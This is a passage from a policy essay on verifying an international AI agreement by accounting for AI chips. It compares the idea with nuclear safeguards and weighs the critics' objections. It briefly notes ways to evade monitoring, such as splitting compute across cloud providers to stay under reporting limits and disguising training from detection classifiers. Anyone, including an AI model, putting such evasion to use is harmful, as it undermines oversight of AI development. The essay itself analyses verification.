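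Cloud companies already record much of what inspectors would want, such as how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari says these records could be used now, though each company sees only its own customers. A developer could divide its work among several companies and stay below the reporting limit at each. To catch this, someone would have to combine the companies' records, and each company would have to find out who really owns its customers. Only two of the eight proposals include identity checks by computing providers.

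Software can also help tell AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power use and network traffic recognized training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That accuracy was measured under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

Renting out chips does have one advantage for inspectors. The host country keeps the chips and can cut a customer off, which it can't do after a sale.

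### The chips already sold

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten say that about 78 per cent of leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI lists 1.1 million in China and attributes the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced.

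Sales records are a good start for a ledger of chips. South Africa convinced inspectors that its first declaration was complete because it had kept 15 years of records. For chips, manufacturers and resellers hold much of the equivalent record, and they don't all share the owner's reasons to hide something. But an inspector who knows which company bought a chip may still not know which building it is in, and the smuggling cases show how quickly sales records go out of date.

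Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from old chips depends on how many are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They are responding to the argument that old chips hardly matter because new production will soon far outnumber them. I find their response convincing for a fixed ceiling. If 30,000 H100s are enough to break the rule, it makes no difference whether the world has 20 million other chips now or 200 million later. Scher and colleagues would therefore have intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips, since they expect the US and China each to assume that the other was holding some back.

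### Few factories and short useful lives

New chips are easier to control than most nuclear equipment because their production depends on fewer companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls many goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, and Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each. For AI chips, ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

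An agreement could therefore place inspectors at a few factories and register each chip before it left. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They add that governments could stop production if inspectors no longer trusted the tracking, which would be drastic but possible with so few plants. The IAEA never had such a convenient starting point, because Iraq and Iran could make centrifuge parts in ordinary workshops.

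The rules would also cover only a small part of the chip industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors would have no reason to count phones and laptops. This could change if developers learned to train powerful models on large numbers of gaming computers.

Hidden chips lose their value faster than hidden uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and Syria's undeclared metal was still there when inspectors arrived in 2026. A secret stock of H100s falls further behind the best equipment every year, so it gradually stops mattering to an agreement meant to monitor the leading projects. But better training methods let the same chips do more each year, so they matter more over time if the agreement is meant to prevent one particular AI capability.

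The concentration of factories may not last either. Ansari thinks so few companies will control production for about as long as it takes to develop and spread the missing security hardware. China already makes its own AI chips, as Huawei's campus at Horinger shows. An agreement would also need inspectors in Chinese factories, which would be easier to arrange before there were many such factories.

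### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security scholars, reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an ingredient a few governments can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better software reduces the need for them.

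Their third argument is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a state has one, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence could change this, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is weaker against chip accounting than against controls on AI as a whole, because an agreement limited to large clusters of specialized chips would not affect most users or nearly any other computers. Nuclear technology also has many peaceful uses, and safeguards exist so that states can pursue them.

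Both sides can cite the same figures on smuggling. Chips clearly got past American export controls, but those controls were meant to deny chips to a rival, so the smuggling is weaker evidence about an agreement that the rival has joined. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as a kind of export cartel, but that is only part of it, since safeguards also cover states that hold nuclear material openly and legally.

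Governments have also managed to limit things that vary by degree. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which capped the size of warships, and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An agreement therefore does not require a sharp line, but AI differs from battleships and bombs because a given capability becomes three times cheaper to match every year.

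The critics are most persuasive about free models that are slightly less advanced than the best. If these models can do most of what companies, armies and criminals want, governments will gain little by counting the chips used to train the best ones. Supporters of chip controls concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues expect controls to delay the spread of an ability more than prevent it, and want governments to use that time to prepare.

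Horowitz and Kahn would rely instead on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. These are good precedents for regulating products whose makers want approval to sell them. They offer little help with a government training a model in secret, which is the kind of problem safeguards were meant to solve. The two approaches could coexist, since they deal with different risks.

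### Who would agree, and in return for what

Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons, and comprehensive inspections applied to everyone else. An agreement on AI would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the most chips, so the great powers themselves would be inspected. The American-Soviet arms treaties, in which each side checked the other, are closer precedents for this. Following those treaties, Scher and colleagues support separate American and Chinese verification alongside the shared technical body.

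Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because China doesn't recognize it as a state. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent, since Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the Agency and the United States.

Smaller countries would also want something in return. The NPT offered them peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, along with security benefits, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that refuse. Baker and colleagues mention that exporters could replace broad bans with checks on how buyers use the chips, which might appeal to states now under export controls. That comes close to the original nuclear bargain of technology in return for inspection. But a council on which two powers hold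 vetoes would invite the complaint non-nuclear states have made for decades, that powerful countries write the rules for weaker ones.

Secrecy may be the hardest issue for the two powers to settle. A data centre can hold a company's most valuable models alongside military and intelligence work, and records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing. Brazil could hide its centrifuges at Resende behind walls and coverings, but inspectors of AI work need to learn something about the computing itself. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that would test a model and release only a small result, such as whether the model passed. These methods still need much development.

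Daley argues that better analysis could make agreement harder. As AI improves, an inspector can infer more from harmless-looking records, including old ones, so the inspected government will want to hand over less. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which deepens the fear of spying.

Declaring a site's location also makes it easier to attack. Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and each could deter an attack. Iran's experience is a warning for weaker states. Its declared enrichment plants came under attack, and it now resists telling inspectors where its uranium is.

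Daley suggests a bargain that would restrict both powers less than a ceiling, since both could continue development. Each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other confirm them, and in return would get warning of what its rival was doing. This could appeal to two governments that expect to stay roughly level. But a government that believed a short lead would bring lasting dominance would have no reason to give up the advantage of surprise, and Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest where none exists.

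Governments that want an agreement can still fail to reach one because they disagree about how much inspection to allow. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required on-site inspections.
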